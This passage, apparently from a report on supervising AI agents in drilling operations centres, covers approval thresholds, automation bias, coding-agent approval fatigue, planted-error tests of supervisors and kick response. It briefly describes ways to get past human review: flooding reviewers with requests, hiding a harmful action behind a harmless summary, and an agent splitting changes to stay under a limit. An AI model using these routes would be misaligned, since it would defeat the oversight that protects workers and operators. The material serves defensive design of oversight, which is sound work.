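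A company can't test every possible number of agents in all conditions. Crandall and Cummings (2007) make this point about robots in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, and look for measurements that predict how a team will perform when its size changes. Queue calculations can help by ruling out ratios of agents to supervisors that are obviously too high. If the calculated waits are already unacceptable with ten agents, the company has no reason to run an expensive trial with fourteen.

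Trials can show that a supervisor has too many agents more easily than they can show that the number is safe. If supervisors respond in time in all of twenty trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. Few companies will run that many, so most can't rely on the supervisor alone where a missed escalation could kill someone.

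The ratio can change during the day. Some crews in Halden coped with hard scenarios by postponing planned work or running fewer reactors at full power. A drilling centre could stop drilling ahead on some rigs during a storm while keeping their mud pumps running, or call in a second supervisor when the forecast is bad. *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* assumes that small crews will have an outside support team at least in exceptional circumstances. If a centre's ratio depends on such help, the trial should include the time it takes to arrive.

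The company also needs to repeat the assessment when the agents change. If a software update makes each agent escalate 0.8 times an hour instead of 0.6, the mean wait with ten agents rises from 9 minutes to 24, even with the same number of supervisors.

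## Where to set the thresholds for approval and escalation

Thresholds largely determine how many escalations the agents send, which affects how long each one waits. Engineers have to decide what each threshold measures and where to set the limit.

### What a threshold can measure

The mud pumps can illustrate seven common measures. The limits are invented.

| Measure | When the agent asks | What can get past it |
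|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | The rate would change by more than 100 litres a minute | A small change when the well is already close to its pressure limit |
| Rate of change | The rate would change by more than 50 litres a minute within one minute | A slow drift in the wrong direction |
| Possible loss | A mistake could cost more than $500,000 | A loss that nobody thought of |
| Reversibility | The crew could not undo the effect | Damage that happens before anyone undoes the action |
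| The agent's confidence | The agent's score is below 0.8 | A confident mistake |
| Novelty | Conditions differ from those in the agent's tests | A familiar action based on a faulty sensor |
| Cumulative effect | Changes since the last approval add up to more than 100 litres a minute | A single small change at a bad moment |

The size of a change is the easiest to measure, but an extra 50 litres a minute may be harmless at a flow rate of 1,900 but crack the rock at 2,140. A limit on the predicted pressure at the bottom of the well tracks this risk more closely, provided the prediction is good. A limit on the rate of change restrains an agent that swings the pumps up and down, but it can also delay an urgent correction.

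The company cares most about possible loss, which somebody has to estimate. Engineers can do this in advance for each class of action. If the agent estimates the loss itself, the misreading that led it to propose a bad action may also lead it to underestimate the loss.

Whether an action can be undone does not indicate how bad its effect is. An agent cannot unsend a routine message to a parts supplier, so a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce many trivial requests.

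Novelty thresholds let routine work through, even though it can go badly wrong. BSEE's *Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025), an alert from the US offshore safety regulator, describes monthly maintenance on a drillship. A seaman used the wrong control panel, about 10 feet from the right one, and closed valves on the diesel generators. This contributed to a blackout across the whole vessel, and the crew had to disconnect from the well using the emergency disconnect sequence (EDS). The crew had treated the job as routine, so nobody reviewed or authorised it beforehand. No AI agent was involved, but a novelty threshold would also have let the job through, whereas a threshold based on possible loss might have stopped it.

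Small changes can also add up. Twenty increases of 1% are each within a 2% limit, but they compound to raise the pump rate by 22%. The remedy is to keep a running total of changes and test each new proposal against it. The total should reset to zero only when a person approves the new level. If it resets at every shift change, the rate can keep rising each shift. The total also has to include changes by every agent that affects the same pressure, since two agents can each stay within their own limits and together exceed a safe one.

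The same problem is harder to see with language-model agents, because their steps are of different kinds and can't be added up into one number. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing authorisation software judges each request separately. The software may correctly allow an agent to read a confidential file and to send a message outside the company, but the company may want to block the message once the agent has read the file. Tallam works for an AI company and is proposing a product-like design, but anyone can check their own permissions for this gap.

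An engineer could use all seven measures and have the agent ask for approval whenever it exceeds the threshold on any of them. But each measure adds requests, which cost money and take up the supervisor's attention.

### When a request is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the loss it would then cause. A reviewer who catches 70% of wrong actions removes 70% of that expected loss. In return, the company pays for the reviewer's attention and for the delay. The agent should therefore ask when:

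chance the action is wrong × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of attention + cost of delay

For an action with a 1% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $500,000, review would save 0.01 × $500,000 × 0.7, or $3,500 on average. If the supervisor's time costs $50 and the wait costs $5,000 in rig time, asking costs $5,050, so the agent should go ahead. If the possible loss is $5 million, review saves $35,000 on average and the agent should ask. The saving equals the cost of asking at a possible loss of about $721,000, so the company would set the threshold for this class of action there.

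Nearly all of the cost in this example comes from the delay. If the work could continue safely and at no cost while the request waited, asking would cost only $50 and be worthwhile for any loss above about $7,100. A company that wants more human review can therefore plan further ahead, so that the agent makes its request before the action is due.

"Loss" here means the loss that remains after people have corrected the mistake, so it is smaller for reversible actions. The rule leaves out reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of good actions and each wrongful refusal costs $20,000, each approval request costs about $990 more on average.

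The chance of error is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, reviewing the $5 million action saves only $3,500, and the agent should no longer ask. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 actions in a row without a mistake. With less evidence, it should try several plausible rates and see whether the answer changes. Where people could die, a money calculation should not decide whether an agent may act alone. A company should set limits for those cases first, then use the rule for the remaining decisions.

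The catch rate can also fall as the number of requests rises. In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026), the co-founder of a company that sells software to manufacturers argues that beyond a certain density of checkpoints, adding more makes a process less safe. He gives no measurements of where that point lies, but a calculation shows how extra checkpoints could have this effect.

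Lowering the approval threshold can reduce the net benefit of review if the extra requests cause the supervisor to miss more errors. Suppose that each review costs $50 in supervisor attention, delay costs nothing, and every action has a 1% chance of being wrong. In one shift, agents propose ten actions that could each lose $50,000 and forty that could each lose $10,000. If the supervisor reviews only the first ten and catches 70% of the errors, review saves an average of $3,500 and costs $500, for a net benefit of $3,000. The other forty seem worth reviewing too, since at the same catch rate each review would save an average of $70 and cost $50. But if reviewing all fifty reduces the catch rate to 50%, review saves an average of $4,500 and costs $2,500, so the net benefit falls to $2,000.

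Each of the forty extra requests passed the test, but together they left the company worse off because the supervisor reviewed the ten most important requests less effectively. Engineers therefore need to compare complete sets of thresholds, using a catch rate measured at the number of requests each set would produce.

### Why most flagged actions are harmless

Some companies will want software to pick out the suspicious actions. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare.

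Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are wrong. A detector flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right actions | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 requests the supervisor gets, 18 involve errors and the rest, about 84%, are false alarms. This happens even though the detector correctly classifies 90% of errors and 90% of correct actions. Catching all 20 errors would hardly help, since 20 of 118 requests would then involve errors. Reducing false flags from 10% to 1% of correct actions would help far more, because about 18 of 28 requests would then involve errors.

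The detector is useful and its threshold is not too strict, because it separates the actions most worth reviewing from the rest. With the earlier figures of a $500,000 loss and a 70% catch rate, reviewing a flagged action saves about $54,000 on average, more than ten times the $5,050 it costs. Reviewing an unflagged action saves about $800.

The supervisor finds nothing wrong with five requests out of six and may come to expect requests to be fine. Even if they keep catching 70% of the wrong actions they review, they stop fewer than 13 of the 20, because two never reach them and they miss about five of the others.

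### What a confidence score refers to

Even if an agent's confidence score gave the exact chance of error, it would not be enough by itself to decide whether an action needs approval, because the rule also depends on the possible loss. In the earlier example, an action with a score of 0.99 and a possible loss of $5 million needs approval, while one with a score of 0.7 and a possible loss of $1,000 does not.

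*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare advisory system in which language-model agents play roles such as pharmacist, physician and specialist, arranged in three tiers. Each agent rates the risk of a case as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and says whether a higher tier should look at the case. The system can also request a human clinician.

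The final agent's confidence was typically higher when the system requested a human than when it did not. Confidence scores above about 0.9 were mostly for cases that the agents had rated as high or critical risk. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have missed many of the cases that the agents rated as most dangerous.

The score measured how sure the agent was of its risk assessment, and an agent that is sure a patient is in danger ought to call for help. Similarly, an agent on a rig may be 95% sure that the well is losing mud but have little idea whether slowing the pumps will help. Before engineers set a threshold, they need to know whether the score measures the agent's confidence in its diagnosis or in its proposed action.

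The result is weaker evidence about the agents' judgement because they had been instructed to escalate when they were unsure, the risk was high or the case was complex. The pattern therefore partly shows that they followed instructions. The agents also rated the risk themselves. Six doctors who evaluated the system on 20 triage cases agreed moderately on how necessary human oversight was, but did not agree on how well the system had dealt with the safety risks.

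The same trial gives a rare estimate of a catch rate. The system got 8 of the 20 cases right without a doctor's feedback and 12 with it, and the feedback made none of the correct answers wrong. It therefore corrected 4 of 12 errors, or a third, compared with the 70% assumed above. Twenty cases are too few to establish the catch rate, but the result is a reason to try a lower rate in the calculation.

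Kim and colleagues also removed agents from one tier at a time, and performance fell most when they removed the first tier. A company that uses cheaper software to screen requests before a person sees them should expect something similar, since a supervisor cannot review a case that the first filter has approved on its own.

### When a floating rig leaves its well

Offshore drilling has used graded thresholds for decades. Oil & Gas Journal's *Well-specific guidelines adopted for dynamic positioning* traces the idea of setting limits for each well to British guidance from 1982.

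A dynamically positioned rig uses thrusters instead of anchors to stay above the well. Conventional automation controls the thrusters and acts alone while an operator watches. A long pipe called the riser connects the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed. If the rig drifts too far, the riser can damage the well, so the crew can start an emergency disconnection. Automatic equipment then cuts through whatever pipe is in the way, seals the well and releases the riser. On most rigs a person decides when to start the disconnection, but some rigs have a system that starts it at a preset distance.

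Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance* (2012) includes a sample set of limits for such a rig (DP stands for dynamic positioning). These are some of them:

| What the crew monitors | Green | Advisory | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No alarm | More than 3 m from the set position | More than 5 m from the set position | 39 m from the well |
| Thrusters | At least two diagonally opposite pairs running | An alarm on any thruster in use | Fewer than two such pairs running | |
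| Position measurements | Four sources | Three sources | Two sources, or only one type | |
| Control network | Both networks working | Alarms or poor performance | One network lost | Both lost |
| Other vessels | More than 500 m away | Will pass within 500 m | Collision possible | Collision imminent |
| **Response** | Continue | Consult and assess the risk | Stop work and prepare to disconnect | Start the emergency disconnection |

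At every status except green, the crew notifies a fixed list of people, including the driller, the ship's master, the chief engineer and the client. The advisory status lets them discuss a problem without having to stop work.

Many of the limits concern backup equipment, not position. A rig exactly above its well can still go to yellow if it loses one of its two control networks, because one more failure could leave the crew unable to hold position. Operations centres could use the same idea for agents, for instance by requiring approval for ordinary actions when only one pressure sensor is still working.

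Engineers calculate the red limit backwards from the damage. In the sample, they assume that the rig loses all power in a once-a-year storm with 41-knot winds. It would take 142 seconds to drift to the point where the riser has to be free. They subtract the disconnection time and work out how far the rig would drift in the time left, which gives a red circle of 39 metres.

The industry standard requires the emergency disconnect sequence to finish in under 90 seconds (Fleece, 2015, *Case Study of Emergency Disconnect Sequence in the Gulf of Mexico*). If it took the full 90, the crew would have 52 seconds to notice the power loss, decide and press the button. Restarting the thrusters after a blackout also takes about 90 seconds in the sample, so a crew that waited to see whether the restart worked would have too little time left to disconnect.

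One of Fleece's cases shows that this temptation is real. On 5 November 2006, an electrical failure stopped a drillship's thrusters at 6:56 a.m. The ship crossed its yellow circle, 81 feet from the well, at 6:58 and its red circle, at 136 feet, a minute later. The crew disconnected at once. Thrusters began to come back at 7:00, which might have made the decision look hasty, but at 7:02 the ship lost all power again. It drifted 1,456 feet before it stopped.

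The limits also depend on what the crew is doing. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Drill Down, Issue #8* (2016) describes a drillship that was about to pump cement into a well. The ship's guidelines required advisory status for that job even in good weather, because losing position during it would be very serious. When the wind rose to 55 knots that evening, the ship's leaders met, moved to yellow status, started every generator and stopped the cementing. Gusts later approached 100 knots, and the ship held its position.

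Sometimes the blowout preventer contains equipment that it cannot cut, so the crew cannot disconnect quickly. The Marine Technology Society has a separate sample checklist for these periods, with only green and advisory columns. It covers how the crew should set up the generators, whether they have tested the backup systems since arriving, and whether a qualified engineer is in the engine control room. These checks have to come before the work starts because the crew may have no quick way out later. Likewise, checks have to come before an agent begins a sequence that nobody can safely interrupt.

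### Disconnecting too early or too late

A false disconnection is expensive because the crew has to recover the equipment and reconnect before drilling can resume. Brookes Bell's *Navigating Risks* puts the cost of drilling downtime at hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions. BSEE reports one false disconnection that happened while workers were investigating a network fault on a control panel. The blowout preventer closed on an electric cable the crew was using to take measurements in the well, and the rig disconnected from the well. Even a justified disconnection can do harm, since both drillship incidents in BSEE's 2025 alert caused pollution.

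Leaving too late can be far worse. The U.S. Coast Guard warns that losing position during a critical activity can lead to loss of control of the well, deaths and pollution. gCaptain reports that a drillship in the Gulf of Mexico suffered major damage in October 2020 because it stayed on location too long before Hurricane Zeta, which people on board had underestimated.

The expected-loss rule can be adapted to this choice. Suppose that disconnecting costs $3 million and that staying until the riser damages the well costs $300 million. The crew should disconnect as soon as the chance of that damage exceeds 1%. Of 100 disconnections made exactly at that point, 99 would turn out to have been unnecessary, and the limit would still be right. (The dollar figures are invented, and real ones would differ from well to well.)

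A good limit can look too cautious for years, and people will want to relax it, sometimes with good reason. 2H Offshore's *Improved DP System Failure Simulation For Drilling Riser Emergency Disconnect* (2014) notes that engineers commonly assume a complete loss of positioning, although a partial loss is more likely, and that this simplification may cause unnecessary downtime. A better simulation is a sound reason to move a limit, but a run of false alarms is a sound reason only if it changes the estimate of the risk.

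Limits based on forecasts can fail when the forecast is wrong. In the second incident in BSEE's 2025 alert, a waterspout hit a drillship and the wind rose quickly to about 60 knots, although the latest forecast had not predicted anything so severe. The crew still had live measurements to act on, and moved from yellow to red as the load on the thrusters increased and the ship began to drift.

A threshold also works only if the response it triggers is available. In another of Fleece's cases, from 2012, someone accidentally pressed a button that took a drillship partly out of automatic positioning. The order to disconnect came when the ship was 131 feet off the well, but it had no effect because the crew had shut off power to the blowout preventer for a test. The ship moved 195 feet away before its operators brought it back. For an agent, the equivalent would be escalating to a supervisor whose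 stop command is down for maintenance. The agent's operating envelope should shrink whenever the stop command is unavailable.

### Who owns the limits

The rig's sample guidelines have one signature line for the owner and another for the client. That makes sense because the two may want different limits. The client loses money when drilling stops, while the owner's vessel and crew are at risk if it continues too long. Agreeing in advance also means nobody has to negotiate during the minute between yellow and red.

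Panigrahi argues that factory operations staff should own the thresholds, with IT and the software supplier helping to implement them. Suppliers want settings that suit many customers, and IT departments care mainly about uptime and security. Neither knows what a false escalation costs on a particular production line or what could go wrong if one is missed.

He is right about the knowledge, but operations managers also answer for production, which gives them a reason to loosen a limit that keeps interrupting it. One safeguard is to make tightening easier than loosening. A supervisor could lower a threshold at any time during the shift, while raising it would need the signature of someone responsible for safety who has no production target. The U.S. Coast Guard partly credits the good outcome in the cementing case to the crew's freedom to stop work without repercussions. Supervisors need similar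 protection to tighten limits in practice.

The owner also has to keep the limits current. ABS, an organisation that sets technical standards for ships and offshore rigs, recommends regularly updating the yellow and red circles to account for weather, riser tension and mud weight. If the crew switches to heavier mud, for example, last week's limit may be wrong. Thresholds for agents need a review when the process changes and when the software is updated, since an update can alter the error rate used in the calculation.

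### Records that show a limit is wrong

For every request, the company should record which threshold triggered it, how far the proposal exceeded the limit, what the supervisor decided, and how long the decision took. It also needs to check later whether the proposed action was right, because a long run of approvals could mean either that the limit is too strict or that the supervisor has stopped examining the requests.

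Panigrahi suggests tracking the escalation rate, how long people take to resolve escalations, and whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correction. The last is the most useful for setting a confidence threshold. Of the actions an agent scores at about 0.9, roughly nine in ten should be right. If the escalation rate stays flat as the workload grows, Panigrahi takes it as a sign that the model isn't learning to recognise routine cases. That may be true of some agents, but a fixed controller given more of the same work should escalate at a steady rate.

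Actions that never reached a supervisor are harder to check. In the detector example, 2 of the 884 unflagged actions were wrong. An auditor who examined 100 of them at random would miss both errors almost 80% of the time. Auditors can work more efficiently by starting from scrap, damage and near misses, then checking which threshold the action behind each one passed and by how much. They can also look more closely at actions just below a limit. If an agent with a limit of 100 litres a minute makes many changes of 95 to 99, it may be splitting larger changes into permitted pieces, even if nobody intended it to.

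The rigs' status colours provide another test of the thresholds. A form attached to the Marine Technology Society's samples lets crews voluntarily report incidents in which a rig went from green to red. The crew names the cause and the row of the table that applied, and states whether the incident has changed the rig's operating limits. When a rig goes straight from green to red, the crew has had no time to prepare, so the advisory and yellow limits in that row may be too loose or may measure the wrong thing. A centre can search its own records for similar cases, in which an agent reported nothing unusual until it handed over an emergency.

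## Whether supervisors examine what they approve

Requiring approval protects a well only if the supervisor would refuse a bad request. Software can make an agent wait for an answer without ensuring that the supervisor considers the request. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses to obtain permission, clarification or other input. A system meets that definition even if the supervisor approves requests without reading them.

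Sending fewer requests only partly helps, because approval fatigue is only one reason a bad request is approved. A supervisor with automation bias can read the week's one bad request and still trust the agent over the other evidence. A complacent supervisor who hasn't checked the pressure reading for an hour has nothing to compare the request with.

### Experiments on complacency and bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both problems. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. In a typical experiment, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They overlooked many of the faults that the automation missed, but caught many more when the gauges were their only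 task. A supervisor who follows eight agents, takes calls and writes reports is more like the participants who had several tasks.

Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, as a supervisor does when approving a bad request. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent bias.

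The best-known figures on the effects of more automation come from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It found that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

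Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated a correlation that would be +1 if results always improved as automation increased, and −1 if they always got worse. For performance with working automation, the correlation averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. For performance when the automation broke down and participants had to do the task by hand, it averaged −0.34 across nine. For situation awareness, meaning how well people knew what the system was doing, it averaged −0.29 across eleven. Managers can't use these figures to estimate how many extra errors to expect, because they show only how consistent the pattern is.

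The situation awareness figure is the most relevant to approvals, because the researchers treated following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. It is also uncertain, since more automation reduced awareness in five of the eleven experiments, had no effect in four and increased it in two.

The fall in performance after a breakdown was much steeper, at −0.90, when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An approval request involves the second kind of automation, since the agent has already chosen the pump rate and the supervisor only has to accept it. However, the meta-analysis's table shows that only two experiments contribute to this figure, so it is only a reason to test requests that leave more of the choice to the supervisor.

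### Do the results hold for trained operators?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that all but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. They accept that the results may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but argue that a control room is different and that the few experiments with professionals show little sign of the pattern. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked with four degrees of automated procedures in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a complete control room. More automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and situation awareness improved.

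In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later presented such a study as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not a proper test. Their objection is fair for the earlier results at least, which include no figure for performance after a breakdown, when the effect should be strongest. Simulator studies also use few crews, so they can easily miss a real effect.

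Experts are probably affected too, but nobody knows how large the effect is in a control room. None of these experiments followed supervisors for months while they approved thousands of good requests and a handful of bad ones.

### How users of coding agents approve requests

The largest body of data on approvals in daily work comes from programmers. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language-model agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default setting, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue over time.

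Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic notes that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The company nevertheless changed the default on several plans to a mode that lets the agent work for long stretches without asking. It reports that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic ran the tests itself and benefits when customers use the agent more. Even if the result holds, it may be better evidence that manual review had become weak than that software could replace a supervisor at a plant.

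In February 2026, Anthropic also published a study of how people's habits change with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (exchanges with the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

Interruptions would rise when users switch approvals off, even if they paid no more attention than before, because they can no longer object by refusing a request. A higher interruption rate therefore does not establish that experienced users have moved from approving to watching, or that they watch well. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced in The Greek Courier, adds that some users may be changing the default just to suit their preference for independence. People who reach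 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. The data also do not show whether users interrupted the right actions.

Other developers report the same problem. In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing a reviewer down with requests or by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless summary. That could happen in an operations centre if a language-model agent reads email from outside the company.

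Approval rates in coding are a poor guide to those a control room should expect. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, run tests before anyone uses the code, and leave a request unanswered over lunch. Most programmers are working on a task they set themselves, with the proposed change in front of them. A drilling supervisor cannot see the bottom of the well, may be following several rigs, and has to answer before the readings go out of date. But the supervisor is trained for the job, is responsible for the well, and should get far fewer requests. The habit of approving requests without examining them probably does carry over, since a long series of harmless requests gives anyone less reason to read the next one.

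### Fewer requests and whole plans

The most obvious remedy is to send supervisors fewer requests. In the earlier threshold calculations, forty low-value requests could weaken the review of ten important ones. Companies can reduce the number further by asking supervisors to approve a plan instead of each step.

Grouping steps into plans for approval should help supervisors notice errors, because laboratory research on visual search shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A supervisor who reviews 1,000 steps one at a time will have reason to refuse about 10 of them, or one request in a hundred. If the agent groups the steps into 50 plans of 20, about 9 plans will contain an error, or nearly one request in five.

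The drawback is that the supervisor has to find the wrong step among twenty, and may only skim the list. A plan for the mud pumps should therefore be short and state its conditions: raise the rate to 2,150 litres a minute for ten minutes, check how much rock is coming up, then go to 2,250 if the pressure is still below a given limit. Conventional software should stop the plan if a condition fails, and the agent should need a new approval to change the remaining steps. It is unclear whether supervisors catch more errors this way, because no operations centre appears to have published a comparison.

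### Showing the consequences

Another remedy is to show the supervisor the likely consequences, as in the pump request described earlier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a proposed standard for banks. At the level where a person approves every material action, the approver must also see the specific resource that the action will affect. On a rig, the request would name the well and the pump.

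The experimental support is limited. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays of the automated process reduced the harm from failures. However, it does not conclude that displays don't matter, since it included too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

Designers should show measurements before explanations. A language model's stated reasons do not always match the process that produced its answer, and a fluent explanation may persuade a supervisor who would have doubted the bare numbers. For a few important decisions, the screen could show the readings and ask the supervisor for a pump rate before revealing the agent's proposal. If the supervisor enters 2,100 and the agent proposes 2,300, they have a difference to resolve. This takes longer, so it would suit only decisions that can wait.

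### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 70% of bad requests, two who work independently should catch 91%, because each misses 30% and both miss only 9%. But reviewers who use the same screen are not independent. Suppose that 20% of bad requests look fine to anyone who sees only that screen, perhaps because a sensor is wrong. A reviewer who catches seven in eight of the rest still catches 70% overall, but a second reviewer of the same ability raises the total only to about 79%.

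Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second signature may add less than even this calculation suggests. Each reviewer may also relax because the other is checking. The second reviewer should answer before seeing the first one's decision and use different evidence. For example, an engineer in the centre could check the pressure model while the driller checks how much mud is coming back. Few centres can spare two people for every request, so a company would have to reserve a second review for decisions that could cause serious harm.

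### Planted errors

Airports use threat image projection to check whether screeners are really looking. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then reveals that the threat was fictional if the screener marks the bag as suspicious, or reports a miss if the screener clears it. A miss endangers nobody because the threat isn't real, and the airport gets a record of how many threats its staff detect during ordinary work. The planted images also make threats less rare, which gives screeners more practice and more reason to look.

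An operations centre could do something similar with approval requests:

1. Test software, separate from the agent, creates a faulty request, for example to raise the pump rate to 2,400 litres a minute when the pressure limit allows only 2,250.
2. It marks the request so that the control system will reject the command, even if the supervisor approves it. The supervisor cannot see the mark.
3. As soon as the supervisor answers, the screen reveals the test and points out the evidence against the request.
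4. The software records the answer, the time it took and what else was happening in the centre.

The test software must put the fault in the proposal, because if it falsified a pressure reading, the supervisor might act on it elsewhere, for instance by telephoning the rig and having the pumps slowed. The software should not send tests during an emergency, and should withdraw a test if a real alarm arrives before the supervisor answers. Engineers need to try out the block that stops approved test proposals from being carried out without a live well attached, because a failed block could cause the kind of accident the test was meant to prevent.

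Supervisors may start to assume that any strange request is a test. That does little harm if they refuse it, since they should refuse a real error too. The greater danger is that they learn to recognise the tests. If every planted request has an absurd pump rate, supervisors will score well, but their scores will not show whether they would notice a plausible rate based on an old reading. Test designers should copy errors that agents have made, including subtle ones.

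Baggage screening shows that an employer can measure misses during real work without letting anything dangerous through. It is weaker evidence that planted requests would make supervisors more careful, because a screener can decide from the image within seconds, whereas a supervisor may need ten minutes and a phone call. Frequent tests would also use up attention that supervisors need for real requests.

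Test results accumulate slowly. If a supervisor catches 28 of 40 planted errors, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. At one test per shift and fifteen shifts a month, forty tests take almost three months. A company can learn about the centre as a whole sooner by pooling results across supervisors, but it should be slow to rank individuals on so few tests.

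### Why a 99% approval rate proves nothing

Hsu and colleagues would treat a claim of human approval as false if the logs show "reflexive acceptance". That is a good principle, but an auditor needs to know what reflexive acceptance looks like in a log. A high approval rate is not enough. In each of these invented centres, the supervisor approves 990 of 1,000 requests:

| Centre | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Share of bad requests caught |
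|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0% |
| C | 30 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 33% |

The supervisor in A is perfect, while the one in B is no better than refusing requests at random. The approval rate does limit how many errors a supervisor can have stopped. If a supervisor refuses 1% of requests and a later audit finds that 3% of all requests were bad, at least two-thirds of the bad ones got through. By the same reasoning, Claude Code's 97% approval rate would be alarming only if clearly more than 3% of the requests deserved refusal.

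Several measures together are more informative:

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Approval after 3 seconds, when the request takes 30 seconds to read | The supervisor may already know the problem, or may leave a request open during a phone call |
| Edit rate | The supervisor never changes a proposal | The proposals may be good, or the screen may make editing awkward |
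| Refusal rate | Refusals disappear as requests become more frequent | The agent may have improved |
| Share of planted errors caught | The supervisor approves errors that the evidence on the screen would have revealed | The tests may be easier or harder than real errors |

Supervisors can game all of the first three. They can wait out a minimum reading time before clicking, or change 2,300 to 2,290 if managers want to see edits. Planted errors are harder to catch without reading, but a supervisor who refused everything would catch them all, so the company also has to count refusals of good requests.

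### The missing catch rates

No drilling centre, control room or emergency centre appears to have published the share of bad requests its supervisors catch. The closest figure in this field comes from the healthcare trial by Kim and colleagues, in which doctors' feedback corrected 4 of 12 errors. Those doctors were reviewing test cases for a study, so the result doesn't show how many errors an engineer would catch in the tenth hour of a night shift.

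Useful results would include the number of planted errors of each type, the number supervisors caught, the number of requests per shift and the hour at which each test arrived. Companies would also need to report real errors that reached the equipment after an approval, because planted errors cover only the mistakes somebody thought to copy. If supervisors caught nine in ten subtle errors with five requests a shift but only a third with fifty, companies would have good reason to keep prior approval for rare decisions and drop it for routine ones. If they caught only a third even with five requests, supporters of prior approval would have to stop counting it as protection against serious accidents.

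## Whether drilling supervisors can take over in time

If a supervisor approves a bad request or an agent fails, someone may have to take control of a well that is already in trouble. One of the most urgent reasons to take over is a kick, in which gas, oil or water from the rock enters the well. The driller in the cabin, who increasingly supervises automated equipment, is usually the one who takes over. An engineer at a remote centre can normally only telephone the rig.

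### What happens during a kick

A kick starts when the pressure of the mud falls below that of the fluid in the surrounding rock. This can happen because the mud is too light, because the crew pulls the pipe out so fast that it sucks fluid in, or because mud drains into cracks until the column of mud is too short. The incoming fluid pushes mud out of the well, so more mud comes back than the pumps send down and the level in the surface tanks rises. The bit may also suddenly drill faster, and mud may keep flowing after the pumps stop.

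The driller lifts the bit off the bottom, stops the rotation and the pumps, checks whether the well is still flowing, and closes the blowout preventer. This takes minutes. The crew then spends hours pumping in heavier mud while letting the gas out slowly through an adjustable valve called a choke.

Delay is dangerous because gas expands as it rises. If 1,000 litres of gas enter the well at a pressure of 400 bar, they will take up about 10,000 litres where the pressure is 40 bar (ignoring the change in temperature). The expanding gas pushes out more mud, which lowers the pressure on the rock and lets in more gas. On a floating rig, gas that has already passed the blowout preventer on the seabed will keep rising towards the crew even if the preventer closes perfectly.

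Shallow gas gives even less warning. Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident* describes a crew who were permanently plugging a well and cut its steel casing 160 metres below the seabed. Soon afterwards, water and an estimated 930 kg of gas gushed onto the rig. One of the 114 people on board suffered minor injuries.

Some harmless events look like kicks. Cracks in the rock can take in mud while the pumps run and return it when they stop, so the well flows even though no gas has entered. If the crew responds with heavier mud, they may widen the cracks and lose more mud. The driller therefore has to work out where the extra mud is coming from, and having watched the well for the past few hours helps.

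### How long each step takes

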